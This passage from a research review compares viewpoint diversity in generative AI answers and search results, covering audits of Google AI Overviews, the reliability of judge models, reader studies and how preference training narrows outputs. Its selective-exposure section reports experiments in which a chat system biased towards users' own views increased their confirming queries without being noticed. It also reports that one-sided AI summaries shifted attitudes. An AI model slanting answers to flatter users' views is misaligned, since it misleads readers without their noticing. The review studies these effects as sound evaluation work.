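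Newer models generally gave more diverse answers than older ones, and Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains. Qwen was the only model family without an upward trend. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and OpenAI has since replaced it, so the gap with search results may have narrowed or closed.

Larger models were less diverse. Models with up to about 8 billion parameters scored 219 points higher than medium-sized ones, and those with at least 27 billion scored 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more, so their text on a topic is more predictable. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5, but it is probably larger than any of the open models in the study, so size can't be decisive.

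Some of these findings depend on the measure. The researchers also scored the same responses by the average similarity of their embeddings, a common measure of diversity. Search results were still more diverse, but the effects of retrieval and model size disappeared, and most models showed little change over time.

The advantage of search applies to people in aggregate, since hardly anyone reads 40 pages on a topic or sends a model 200 prompts about it. Rarefaction makes the samples equally complete, but it doesn't equalise the reading time. The prompts also asked for essays and similar texts, whereas the search query was just the name of the topic.

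### Counting concepts in snippets and single answers

Kirsten and colleagues used data closer to what one person sees. They sent 4,706 queries about politics, science, shopping and everyday matters to Google's ordinary search and five generative systems: Google's AI Overviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity Sonar and two versions of GPT-4o. For each query, they used one answer from each generative system and only the titles, URLs and snippets of the top ten search results.

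For each query, GPT-4o read the output of all the systems and proposed a list of concepts. GPT-4o mini then marked which concepts each output contained. A system's coverage is the share of listed concepts that its output contains. Because the list comes from the systems' output, it can't include concepts that they all left out.

By this measure, the formats were about equal. Google's ordinary results covered 78% of the concepts, and the generative systems covered 71% to 78%. The first five search results were usually enough for high coverage. But each generative system shared only 60% to 68% of its concepts with the ordinary results, so two people could get equally broad accounts that differed in about a third of their content.

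Search had an advantage on the tenth of queries where the systems agreed least, with median coverage of 67% for ordinary results, 55% for AI Overviews and 48% for the version of GPT-4o that can search but doesn't have to. Many of these queries were vague or ambiguous, such as "what is an example of inequality?", which could be about mathematics or society. When asked "who is john malone at cc", both versions of GPT-4o described a professor and the other systems described a billionaire businessman, whereas a list of results can include both. The advantage is in covering several meanings of a query, and it may not carry over to a clear question on which people disagree.

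In a pilot on 60 of the queries, the researchers also tried full pages. The pages together covered 95% of the concepts, compared with 50% to 67% for the generative systems. Some of the extra material was of little use. For example, only the full pages contained the concept "Cold War Context" for a query about when Tetris was created. Still, the pilot shows that measured coverage depends heavily on whether an evaluator looks at snippets or full pages.

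### Answers that change between runs

A single generated answer is a less reliable sample of a system than a single list of search results. Kirsten and colleagues tested this with 209 yes-or-no questions from chatbot logs. Between 9% and 27% of the replies changed category within five minutes, and the figures after a day were almost the same. These rates are probably higher than for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions for which another model rated yes and no about equally likely.

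Many of the changes had nothing to do with viewpoints. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, Google's AI Overview first answered no, then five minutes later answered yes. An evaluator who pooled the two answers would count them as two positions, although one is wrong.

The sources also change. Over two months, only 18% of pages appeared in both runs of AI Overviews, compared with 45% for ordinary search, though the share of concepts covered barely changed. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* tested small edits to the query, such as replacing "what is" with "what's". It measured similarity with rank-biased overlap, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top sources. The edits reduced the similarity between two runs from 0.69 to 0.49 for AI Overviews, and from 0.86 to 0.74 for ordinary results. An evaluator should therefore vary the wording as well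 as repeat the query.

Kirsten and colleagues also labelled the direction of each reply. They found that 55% of the generated answers were affirmative, 19% were negative and 26% were mixed. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 16% of questions on which all ten search results had the same label, because each generated answer has only one label, while the search figure requires ten labels to match. If each result independently had an 80% chance of being affirmative, all ten would be affirmative only 11% of the time. A list with nine affirmative results and one mixed result would be lopsided but wouldn't count towards the 16%.

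### Why the two studies differ

The studies measured different things, so both results can be correct.

| Choice | Wright and colleagues | Kirsten and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text from search | Up to 40 full pages | Ten titles and snippets |
| Generated text | 200 answers per topic | One answer per query |
| Unit | Claims with the same meaning | Broad concepts |
| Score | Effective number of claims | Share of a pooled list |
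| Result | Search at least 18.7% more diverse | About equal |

A broad concept such as "effects on shops" counts once, however many claims a text makes about it. An answer that mentions lost trade in one sentence can tie with a snippet on that concept, even though the page behind the snippet also discusses delivery times, rents and the experience of other cities. In the pilot with full pages, search scored clearly higher even with concepts as the unit, which supports this explanation.

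Neither study measured viewpoints. Claims include both facts, such as the year the Berlin Wall fell, and arguments, such as reasons for limiting free speech, so a source could score well on claims with thousands of details that all support one side. A count of concepts could mark "effects on shops" as present whether a text said closing the centre would help shops or hurt them. A study of viewpoints would need debatable questions and a reference set of viewpoints for each one. It would also need to measure, at several reading budgets, how much of each set is covered by snippets, full pages, single answers and repeated answers.

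### How often AI Overviews appear on political queries

Google shows its AI Overviews above its list of search results, so many people now see both formats together. In the car example, the answer and the top five snippets total 400 words and cover 0.8 of the viewpoints, while ten snippets of the same total length cover all of them. How much this difference matters depends on how often overviews appear for contested questions, and recent audits report very different figures.

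Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending US searches and got an overview for 13.7% of them, but for only 7.5% of those in the politics category. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found overviews for 93.8% of queries asking what a particular US politician is known for. In an audit described in Hertweck's *Restricted (Over)view*, Google showed a summary about half the time for searches about a Swiss ballot proposal to keep the population below ten million. The ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) gives a similar figure for Australia, based on more than 17,000 results pages.

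| Audit | Date and place | Queries | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM+S Centre | April–June 2025, Australia | Politics and news | Nearly half |
| Kirsten and colleagues | September 2025, US | Political issues | 84% |
| Kirsten and colleagues | September 2025, US | Presidential orders | 92% |
| Kirsten and colleagues | September 2025, US | Trending searches | 3% |
| *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* | December 2025, US | Politicians | 93.8% |
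| *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* | December 2025, US | Trending searches | 8.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026, US | Trending political searches | 7.5% |
| Hertweck | April–June 2026, Switzerland | One ballot proposal | About half |

Most of the variation probably comes from the queries. Xu and colleagues got an overview for 64.7% of trending searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. By length, they got one for 3.4% of two-word searches and 58.1% of those with six words or more. The queries about politicians were all full questions, whereas the Swiss ones were mostly the name of the proposal plus a word such as "arguments" or "no".

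Google also says that it holds overviews back on sensitive or fast-changing topics. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, overviews appeared for 4.8% of queries that had started trending within the past five days and 12.7% of older ones. The low rate for trending political searches may therefore be due more to the events being recent than to their being political. This would also explain why two studies found such different rates for trending and settled topics in the same country and month.

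Google sometimes withholds AI Overviews from searches about elections and politics. *Google Search clicks to news publishers rose 8x on Election Day* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that on US election day in November 2026, Google showed live results and news stories instead of AI Overviews. In Australia, Google most often declined to show an overview for searches about political figures and sensitive political topics. *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* (Reuter, 2026) describes an audit by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch before three German state elections, which found Google's decisions about when to show AI results opaque.

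Some of the variation comes from measurement error. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) found overviews that were in the code of a results page but invisible to users, so a program that only searched the code would overcount them. Automated searches can also fail. In the Swiss audit, Bing's rate fell from around 80% to almost zero within days, possibly because Microsoft had detected the automated searches.

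For viewpoint diversity, the most relevant queries are debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to slow global warming. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found that overviews were common on these questions and that 33.4% of the overviews opened with an affirmative or negative reply, compared with 5.6% for Gemini. An overview that opens with "yes" may still cover the other side later, but someone with a small reading budget would see only the "yes".

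### Which sources the overviews use

Overviews often cite different pages from those in the list below them. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* reports that an average of 18% of the pages used by either format appeared in both, and 24% on debate questions. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in overviews were not on the first page of results. Other companies' systems differ from Google's list even more. *Navigating the Shift*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, compared the websites cited by four AI systems with Google's top ten on 1,000 requests for consumer rankings, and found an average overlap of between 4% and 15%.

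Low overlap between generated answers and search results doesn't show that either is less diverse, because ordinary search engines also return different results from each other. The rank-biased overlap between Google's and Bing's ordinary results was 0.14, compared with 0.23 between Google's ordinary results and its overviews. Two lists could also share no pages and still express the same viewpoints.

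Comparing the kinds of source is more informative. On political searches, Xu and colleagues found that social media, video and forum pages made up 13.9% of the citations in overviews and 39.0% of the links on the first page of results. *Answer Bubbles* found a smaller gap in the same direction. Xu and colleagues' result pages had about 32 links each, far more than the usual ten, so much of the social content may have been where few people look.

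Position affects the comparison of credibility too. Using website credibility ratings from 0 to 1, Xu and colleagues found that, across all the links on the page, the sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73 and those in search results averaged 0.61. But for someone who reads only the first search result, the list was slightly more credible, averaging 0.78 compared with 0.74 for the overviews on the same queries. On politicians, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found little difference. Sources with medium or low credibility made up 11.4% of the rated sources in overviews and 10.6% of those in ordinary results.

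The Swiss audit comes closest to a study of viewpoints, because its researchers read the cited pages and labelled their positions. Over nine weeks they collected about 940,000 citations, more than half of which went to 78 pages. Seven people labelled 638 of the most-cited pages, which made up 82% of the citations, as for, against, leaning one way, or an overview of the debate. When two people linked a page to the same ballot proposal, they chose the same position for it 83% of the time.

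The labels give the stances of the cited pages but not the reasons behind them, and they don't cover the summaries. Half the citations go to 78 pages, so adding the reasons by hand would be manageable. An evaluator could then check whether the summaries leave out viewpoints that their sources express.

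## Checking the scores against human judgement and reading behaviour

Most scores for written answers are only as accurate as the judge model that labels the viewpoints. Even an accurate score describes only the viewpoints in the text, which readers may skip or forget.

### Comparing a judge with people

The basic check is to have people label a random sample of the judge's cases without seeing its labels. At least two people should label each case, because a judge can't be expected to agree with people more than they agree with one another.

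People can agree very closely on stance. For *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), two researchers labelled search queries and essay sentences by whether they fitted the writer's existing attitude. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.91 for the queries and 0.95 for the sentences.

Percentage agreement is easier to misread. In this invented example, people and a judge review 100 pairs of an answer and a viewpoint, and decide whether each answer expresses the viewpoint it is paired with.

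| | People: present | People: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: present | 65 | 15 |
| Judge: absent | 5 | 15 |

The judge and the human annotators agree on 80% of the pairs, but chance alone would produce 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% agreement, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.47. The judge also marks 15 of the 30 missing viewpoints as present, which is a serious fault in a test for omissions.

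An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the score:

corrected coverage = (reported coverage − false-match rate) / (detection rate − false-match rate)

Here the judge's coverage score is 0.80. It detects 65/70 = 93% of the viewpoints present and wrongly accepts 50% of those absent. The corrected coverage is (0.80 − 0.50)/(0.93 − 0.50) = 0.70, which matches the coverage from the human labels. The error rates may differ between systems, so people should label some answers from each one.

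Published figures for judges on viewpoint tasks are mostly moderate.

| Judge's task | Study | Agreement with people | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage contain a perspective? | Chen and Choi | F1 of 0.62 | 0.66 for a second person |
| Does an answer express an opinion from Reddit? | Mundada and colleagues | 80% | – |
| Does an answer treat the question as debatable? | Xu, Qi and colleagues | About 80% | – |
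| How well does an answer represent a person's view? | Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Correlation of 0.66 | 0.64 without reading the answer |

Fu and colleagues tested four small open models on an easier task, matching paraphrased viewpoints to the originals. A case counted as correct only if every match was right. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 95% when there were at least as many originals as paraphrases, and from 7% to 60% when there were three originals and three to five candidates. Larger models would probably do better, but real answers are harder to match than paraphrases.

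A judge can also be biased. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that language models that answer no-consensus questions in a balanced way still take sides when they act as judges. For example, they default to "no" on whether cranberry juice helps to prevent urinary tract infections, although the evidence is mixed. A judge that has to choose the better of two answers about car-free centres might therefore favour one side. Asking the judge whether a specific viewpoint is present leaves less room for this bias. Having the judge give a short reason with every label, as the stance judge in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* does, also helps people work out why they disagree with it.

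### Why a judge needs a simple baseline

The automated version of OvertonBench uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge. The model receives a participant's written view and their ratings of seven answers to a question, then predicts their rating of an eighth. On the political questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that the predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Using the average of the person's other seven ratings as the prediction, which ignores the content of the eighth answer, gave an average error of 0.70 points. The judge is therefore only slightly more accurate than a guess based on how generously the person rates other answers.

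The main evidence for the judge is a rank correlation of 0.88 between models' scores from human ratings and their scores from the judge's predicted ratings. The researchers replaced the human ratings with predictions for only one model at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven, which pushes the correlation up. Ranking the models by the two sets of scores the researchers list, one from human ratings and one from predictions, gives a correlation of only 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranks first by the judge's predictions and seventh by human ratings. Without it, the correlation is 0.68.

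Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest using the judge to pick perhaps four to six promising models before running a human study. Five of the judge's top six models were also in the human top six, but six models picked at random from the eight would include 4.5 of them on average. The scores for Grok-4, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro come from this judge alone, so their ranks are quite uncertain.

Their comparison of the judge's errors across participants' sex, ethnicity and political party is worth copying, because a judge that predicted one party's ratings much better than another's could distort the scores without changing its average accuracy much. They found a significant difference only for party, and the effect was tiny.

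### Repeating and changing the test

A score can change because the system writes a new answer or because the judge labels the same answer differently. An evaluator can separate the two causes by having the judge score one answer several times, then score several answers to the same question. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of generative search on Reddit, repeats identical queries to tell lasting patterns from variation between runs.

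A few runs give only a rough estimate of how often a viewpoint appears. If V4 (access) appears in three of ten answers, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 7% to 65%.

Researchers can reword the question to check whether a result depends on one phrasing. Fu and colleagues tried a conversational request, a request for arguments for and against, and a short instruction, and reported that their models' scores barely changed. But asking for arguments on both sides makes the task easier for most systems, so it doesn't test their default behaviour.

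Changing the entailment model used to judge coverage can change scores a lot. Fu and colleagues repeated their evaluation with two other entailment models. On questions with five reference viewpoints, Modular Pluralism, a system that combines several language models, scored 42.7 out of 100 with the original model, 31.4 with one replacement and 60.3 with the other. Coverage scores from different entailment models are therefore not comparable.

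Rankings tend to be more stable, but they can still change. Fu and colleagues write that their trained models consistently outperformed Modular Pluralism. But with ten reference viewpoints and the stricter replacement, Modular Pluralism averaged 26.0, higher than two of the three trained models, which scored 24.0 and 25.8.

A second judge is most informative when it comes from another developer. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rate answer quality, and the two judges ranked five systems in the same order. Both models come from OpenAI, so they may share biases.

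To test for length effects, an evaluator can add 100 words on the history of traffic planning to the car answer. If coverage rises, length is inflating the score. Deleting the passage on V3 (shops and deliveries) should lower coverage by exactly one viewpoint.

It also helps to report answer lengths next to the scores. The final summaries from three of Fu and colleagues' trained models averaged 314 to 349 tokens, compared with 784 for Modular Pluralism, so length is unlikely to explain their higher coverage. These counts leave out the list of viewpoints that the trained models write before the summary, so they understate the models' total output.

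### Feeling represented or finding a view included

A judge can predict human ratings accurately and still be unsuitable for measuring viewpoint diversity. OvertonBench asks people, "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" and its judge predicts their replies. Fu and colleagues argue that the judge often favours an answer with one explicit stance over one with several perspectives, because it estimates whether the whole response represents a single person.

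Suppose five groups of residents each hold one of the viewpoints in the car example. A one-sided answer in favour of closing the centre to cars gets average ratings of 5 and 4 from the two supporting groups, and 1, 1 and 2 from the others. A balanced answer that explains all five viewpoints gets an average of 3.5 from every group. If a viewpoint counts as covered when its group's average rating is 4 or above, the one-sided answer has a coverage of 2/5 and the balanced one has 0/5. The average rating across all groups is higher for the balanced answer, at 3.5 compared with 2.6, so average ratings are worth reporting too.

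Fu and colleagues changed the prompt to ask whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view. The judge should not lower the rating just because other perspectives appear. The researchers describe this as an adjusted setting, not a replacement for the original benchmark. The change suits their models, which they trained to give several perspectives, but their objection to penalising additional perspectives seems right when measuring coverage.

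The new prompt still measures prominence as well as inclusion. A matching view gets a 3 if it is "diluted, buried, or not central", a 4 if it is sufficiently prominent, and a 5 if it is central. An answer with ten viewpoints can hardly make all of them central, so the prompt still penalises breadth to some extent.

The new judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also has less information, because it is given the person's written view but none of their other ratings. In a pilot by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, the same model was off by 0.94 points on the original question when given only the written view, and by 0.64 when also given the person's ratings of other answers. Participants in that pilot rated how well an answer represented them, so the new prompt needs its own human labels.

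Felt representation is the better target for a statement that several groups should accept, such as a summary of a public consultation. Measuring it can also reveal when an answer describes a view in terms its supporters would reject. Inclusion is better for a search engine or a reference work, which aims to tell readers about views they don't hold. It also allows a fairer comparison with search results, because a list of results can include an opposing page even if no single page represents everyone. To measure inclusion, the judge should answer yes or no to whether each viewpoint is present, and the evaluator should measure prominence separately.

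### One-sided rankings and summaries

Researchers call readers' tendency to adopt whatever view dominates the top results the search engine manipulation effect.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, tested biased rankings and AI-generated podcasts together on 483 people. The result pages had five supporting and five opposing results on topics such as abortion, gun control and whether obesity is a disease. The researchers put the supporting results first, the opposing results first, or alternated them. Participants also heard a podcast with the same slant, either before or after seeing the results, and reported their attitude three times.

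Most participants changed their attitude at some point. The change was larger when the podcast came first, and larger on moderately controversial topics than on highly controversial ones. People who encountered opposing viewpoints changed less, particularly when the second format repeated the first. Each results page also had a short AI overview, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of link order.

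The evidence for summaries is cleaner. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, randomly assigned 2,004 people to mock result pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary, at the top or in the middle, that emphasised either benefits or harms, and the control pages had none. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with the control group.

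| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

A quarter of a standard deviation is a small effect for one person, but it could matter across millions of searches. Summaries of benefits influenced attitudes more among people who knew less about the issue or trusted AI more.

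Placing the summary at the top also shifted attitudes more than placing it in the middle, by 0.17 standard deviations for summaries of harms and 0.10 for summaries of benefits. Only the first difference was significant on its own. Placement had no significant effect on intended behaviour or policy support. The attitude result supports giving more weight to text near the top of a page, but it doesn't show how quickly that weight should fall further down. The experiment also didn't include a summary of both sides, so it can't show how much a balanced summary would reduce the shift.

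### Conversational search and selective exposure

The questions readers ask also influence which viewpoints they see. Sharma and colleagues studied selective exposure, the tendency to prefer information that fits one's existing views. They asked 115 people in the US to research universal health care, funding for sanctuary cities or student debt, and then write a short essay. Participants used ordinary search, a GPT-4 chat system, or the same chat system with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents per topic.

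For each person, the researchers took the share of queries that agreed with the person's prior attitude and subtracted the share that went against it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points with ordinary search, 15.0 with chat and 16.2 with chat that linked to its sources. People made only about three and a half queries each, so chat added roughly half a confirming query per person. Showing the sources made no difference.

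Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with one new article that supported their view and one that opposed it. The gap was 0.80 points on a five-point scale after ordinary search, and 1.79 and 1.89 after the two kinds of chat. Chat also affected what people asked, but after one session the systems didn't differ significantly in how much people's attitudes changed or in how one-sided their essays were.

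In a follow-up, 148 new participants used a chat system biased towards or against their view. The researchers compared them with the 75 people who had used a neutral chat system in the first experiment.

| Measure | Biased towards the user | Neutral | Biased against the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of confirming queries | 42.9 points | 15.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Excess of confirming sentences in the essay | 51.7 points | 34.8 points | 15.6 points |
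| Attitude change towards the prior view (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The agreeable system clearly increased confirming queries, and the opposing one did little to reduce them. The essays shifted with the system's bias, though the differences from neutral chat were only marginally significant. People didn't rate the agreeable system as significantly more biased than the neutral one, but they did notice bias against their own views. An evaluator who asks users whether an answer is fair could easily miss a bias towards the users' own views.

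Later studies extend part of this to other subjects. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people learning about nutrition started with narrower, more personal questions in ChatGPT than in Google. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) found that people searching for live events explored fewer of three categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre) with chat. Both studies measured the breadth of searches, not whether queries confirmed a political opinion, so neither is a replication.

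Getting people to look beyond an AI answer isn't easy either. *MetaCues* (2026) tested an interface meant to encourage critical engagement with AI answers, and analysed data from 146 people. Those using it clicked more links and spent longer outside the interface than those using the basic version, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Evaluators should test each format with the questions people actually ask in it. If chat users ask "Why are car-free centres good for the air?" and search users type "car-free city centres", neutral test questions will overstate how many viewpoints chat users see.

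### How often people click

The pages linked from an answer or a results list can add viewpoints only if someone opens them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing data from 900 US adults who had agreed to tracking in March 2025. The data covered 68,879 Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | With an AI summary | Without one |
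|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

These figures don't show that summaries halve clicks. Google shows summaries more often for questions and long queries, and people may need fewer clicks for those anyway. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which produced a summary, so some people may originally have seen a different page. It collected at most three links per summary, which could make the 1% slightly too low. PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025) reports Google's objection that the method was flawed and the queries unrepresentative.

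Most visits led to no click on a result, with or without a summary, so a score based on full pages describes text that few searchers read. For measuring viewpoint diversity, these low click rates matter more than the difference between them. People may click more when a question is debatable, but Pew didn't examine such questions separately. The median summary was only 67 words long. The first 67 words of the car answer cover only one viewpoint in full, V1 (cleaner, safer streets), so evaluators should include a reading budget of 67 words.

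### Linking a measure to readers

Among the measures of ranked lists, DUO has the most direct evidence of an effect on readers, since Ziems and colleagues found that it helped predict changes in opinion. OvertonBench's human scores also come from readers, but they measure whether people feel represented, not whether people learn about other views. The experiments on summaries and chat show that one-sided material can influence people, but these experiments compared conditions and didn't test whether a coverage or balance score predicted the size of the effect.

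An evaluator could test coverage directly with a fairly small experiment. They would write two versions of the car answer with the same length and tone, but in one of them replace the 20 words on charging drivers with V4, the argument about disabled access. A day later, readers would list every argument they remembered. If 10% of readers mentioned disabled access without having read about it and 25% did after reading about it, about 100 readers per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a shift in attitude as large as the one Xu and colleagues found would take about 250 readers per version.

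## Whether training for helpfulness narrows the viewpoints in answers

An answer might omit V4, the argument about disabled access, because the model never learned it or because helpfulness training taught the model to prefer answers without it. The mathematics of the training also allows the opposite effect, in which the model learns to mention more viewpoints than before.

### How rewards change the mix of answers

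In helpfulness training, a reward model can be used to score a model's answers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that if developers maximise only the average score, the best strategy is to give the top-scoring answer every time. This is true even if the scores capture human preferences perfectly, because any chance of giving the second-best answer lowers the average.

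Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The aim is then to choose the new probabilities *p*(*y*) that maximise:

Σ *p*(*y*) · *r*(*y*) − τ · Σ *p*(*y*) · ln(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*))

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new model and the old one, and τ sets how much it counts. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so this quantity must be the same for every answer:

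*r*(*y*) − τ · ln(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) = constant

Solving for *p*(*y*) gives:

*p*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/τ) / *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so small differences in reward can change the probabilities a lot.

In this invented case, τ is 0.1 and the model has four possible answers to the car question. Three each argue for one viewpoint, and the fourth covers all five viewpoints. The last two columns show the probabilities after training if raters give the multi-view answer a reward of 0.7 or 1.3.

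| Answer | Reward | Before training | After, if multi-view gets 0.7 | After, if multi-view gets 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided A | 1.0 | 45% | 91.0% | 30.1% |
| One-sided B | 0.8 | 30% | 8.2% | 2.7% |
| One-sided C | 0.5 | 20% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Multi-view | 0.7 or 1.3 | 5% | 0.5% | 67.1% |

Training makes the answers less varied whether raters give the multi-view answer a reward of 0.7 or 1.3. The effective number of different answers (the Hill-Shannon measure) falls from 3.3 to 1.4 in the first case and to 2.1 in the second. Average coverage within an answer falls from 0.24 to 0.20 in the first case but rises to 0.74 in the second. The multi-view answer needs a reward of about 0.93 to keep its 5% share, and 1.22 to become as common as A.

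The result also depends on the strength of the penalty, τ. If τ were 1 instead of 0.1, a multi-view answer with a reward of 0.7 would end at 4.3%, close to where it started.

The formula also implies that two answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio. Ideal training therefore wouldn't narrow the choice between equally good answers, but real training can. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers models that can't represent the ideal mix exactly. If the penalty is weak, avoiding bad answers improves such a model's training objective more than staying close to its original mix does, so the model tends to produce only a few of the good ones.

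Some training methods reduce the variety of answers even in theory. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has been shown one correct answer. That answer is usually a common one, and the copy favours similar answers, so common answers become more likely relative to rare ones that are just as correct. In a small simulation with two equally rewarded groups of answers, a model trained this way ended up producing answers from only one group, however strong the penalty was. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, kept both groups with any penalty above zero.

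### Variation between answers before and after training

Korbak and colleagues cite work from 2017 to 2021 in which maximising a reward made text less fluent or more repetitive in tasks such as translation, summarisation and story generation. The early survey tests by Sorensen and colleagues suggested a loss of variety in opinions too.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared five pairs of small open models, with one model in each pair given preference training and the other not. They had each model play 150 people and answer twice as each person, naming the colour that person most associated with each of 199 words. A population counts as diverse if answers differ more between people than between one person's two tries. Real people scored 15.8 on this measure, and every model scored far lower. Preference training reduced the score by a further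 0.5 on average, which is statistically significant but small compared with the gap between models and people.

Researchers also asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and used the answers to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of the same thing. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Among language models, preference training lowered it by 0.08 on average, and the models mostly showed no more variety on politicians than on animals.

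The Gemma pair was a partial exception in both tasks. Two of the untrained models gave so many invalid colours that only three complete pairs remained in the first task, and the trained model in each of those pairs had learned from AI ratings, not human ones. The study is fair evidence that preference training reduces variety in small models, but it tested colours and animals, which are very different from reasons for a policy.

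It's less clear which stage of training is responsible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which fine-tuning on example answers preserved diversity, but direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, reduced it. After DPO, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, got answers that all meant the same thing. For many of those questions, the shared answer may be the true one.

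*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3, an open model, through the same stages and found that the data mattered as much as the method. A version trained on the outputs of only two other models had its sharpest drop in variety during fine-tuning on examples, while with broader data the sharpest drop came at the DPO stage. Reinforcement learning without a penalty for moving away from the starting model then partly reversed the loss of variety in meaning. The effect was modest, but a simple reading of the formula would predict the opposite.

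Less variety can be an improvement if the lost answers were bad. In the Olmo study, nearly all the narrowing on some tasks came from removing errors, while on others most of it was among correct answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted only valid outputs and found that preference-trained models produced more distinct ones than models without that training. Their valid outputs repeated one another more often, but they produced so many more of them that the number of distinct ones still rose. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that a fine-tuned model can be more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data.

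An evaluator should count the distinct reasonable viewpoints in a model's answers before and after training. With a raw similarity score, answers that are off-topic or make no sense would make the untrained model look more diverse.

### Which proposals gain and lose

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin examined which ideas become more or less common after post-training. They asked eight families of open models for the best solution to climate change, using 64 wordings of the question 50 times each, and grouped keywords from the answers into 48 topics. They compared the models before and after all post-training, which includes fine-tuning on examples as well as preference training.

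Renewable energy gained the most. Its odds of appearing in an answer were about 45 times higher with the large trained models than with the small untrained ones. An increase of that size in the odds would take a topic from 10% of answers to about 83%. Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy became less common. In answers from newer commercial models, nuclear energy and carbon pricing appeared more often, but alternative economic systems appeared even less often.

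On poverty and homelessness, the odds of mentioning universal basic income rose about 27-fold, and the odds of mentioning reforms to how landlords operate fell by a factor of about 22. The increase for basic income suggests that the training doesn't simply remove radical proposals.

This is the most useful evidence for anyone worried about a viewpoint like V4, because it shows the same ideas becoming less common across several companies' models. However, the climate prompts mostly asked for one sentence on the "best" or "most promising" solution, which left room for only one or two ideas. Longer answers might bring back many of the others. The trained models also wrote more concisely, so some topics may have lost mentions just because each answer named fewer of them.

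### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

The best-known study of repetition, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), covers only finished models. The researchers sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, which were based on what people had asked a chatbot, and measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto word for word.

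Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. Most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group used weaving. The researchers list pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination as possible causes of this similarity, but do not attribute it to helpfulness training or any other single cause.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the similarity scores lack a proper baseline. Answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. A score of 0.8 looks extreme only when compared with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety,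 so some excess repetition remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

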